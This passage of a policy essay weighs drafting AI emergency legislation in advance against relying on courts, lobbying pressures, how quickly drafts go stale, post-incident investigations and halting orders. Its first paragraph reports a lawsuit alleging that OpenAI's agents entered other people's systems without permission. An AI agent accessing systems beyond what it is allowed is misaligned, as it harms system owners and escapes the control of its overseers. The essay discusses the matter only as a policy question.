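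Dickinson and Frazier would rather let courts apply existing law to new harms. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports one such case, which a legal advocacy group brought against OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group asked a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Lawsuits can compensate victims and make companies more careful, but a court is unlikely to stop an attack that lasts a few days.

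The objection is a strong reason not to pass detailed rules now, but a weak reason not to draft them, since critics can easily correct a draft before it passes. If legislators do pass laws, Dickinson and Frazier want those laws to expire unless renewed, to take effect only when an agency has the expertise to enforce them, and to include a review of their effects. The second condition would be risky for an emergency power, because the agency might still lack that expertise when the crisis came.

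A crisis may also favour whoever has the most drafts and lobbyists. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. In September OpenAI urged members of Congress to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". The company may well be sincere, but it also has an interest in what the law contains. Industry can lose after a scandal, as the accountants did in 2002, but Sarbanes had already got a stricter bill through committee. If safety advocates stopped preparing, companies would still have their own drafts ready.

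Prepared laws can become outdated, and AI changes faster than banking or oil shipping. The federal bills of December were already quite different from those of July. Chatham House's modular drafts would help if somebody keeps revising them. A draft that sets out who may act, for how long and how their decisions can be appealed should stay useful longer than one that lists particular kinds of model. Officials also tend to settle these procedural questions badly when they are in a hurry.

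People may also disagree about what happened. A company might blame a human attacker for something its model did, or a government might exaggerate a flaw to justify an order. Chatham House recommends joint investigations and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. But investigators need information from the companies, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that arbitrary crackdowns would give executives a reason to hide bad news. Reporting duties with predictable consequences would work better than relying on companies to volunteer information that might get their products banned.

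The most serious objection to relying on prepared bills is that the first severe event may leave no time to pass one. An engineered disease could spread for weeks before anyone identified it, and by then suspending the model that helped create it would do little good. Prepared bills would then be useful mainly if governments had enacted some of them before the crisis. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, but the testing measures that might reveal a dangerous model earlier would probably not take effect for 18 months.
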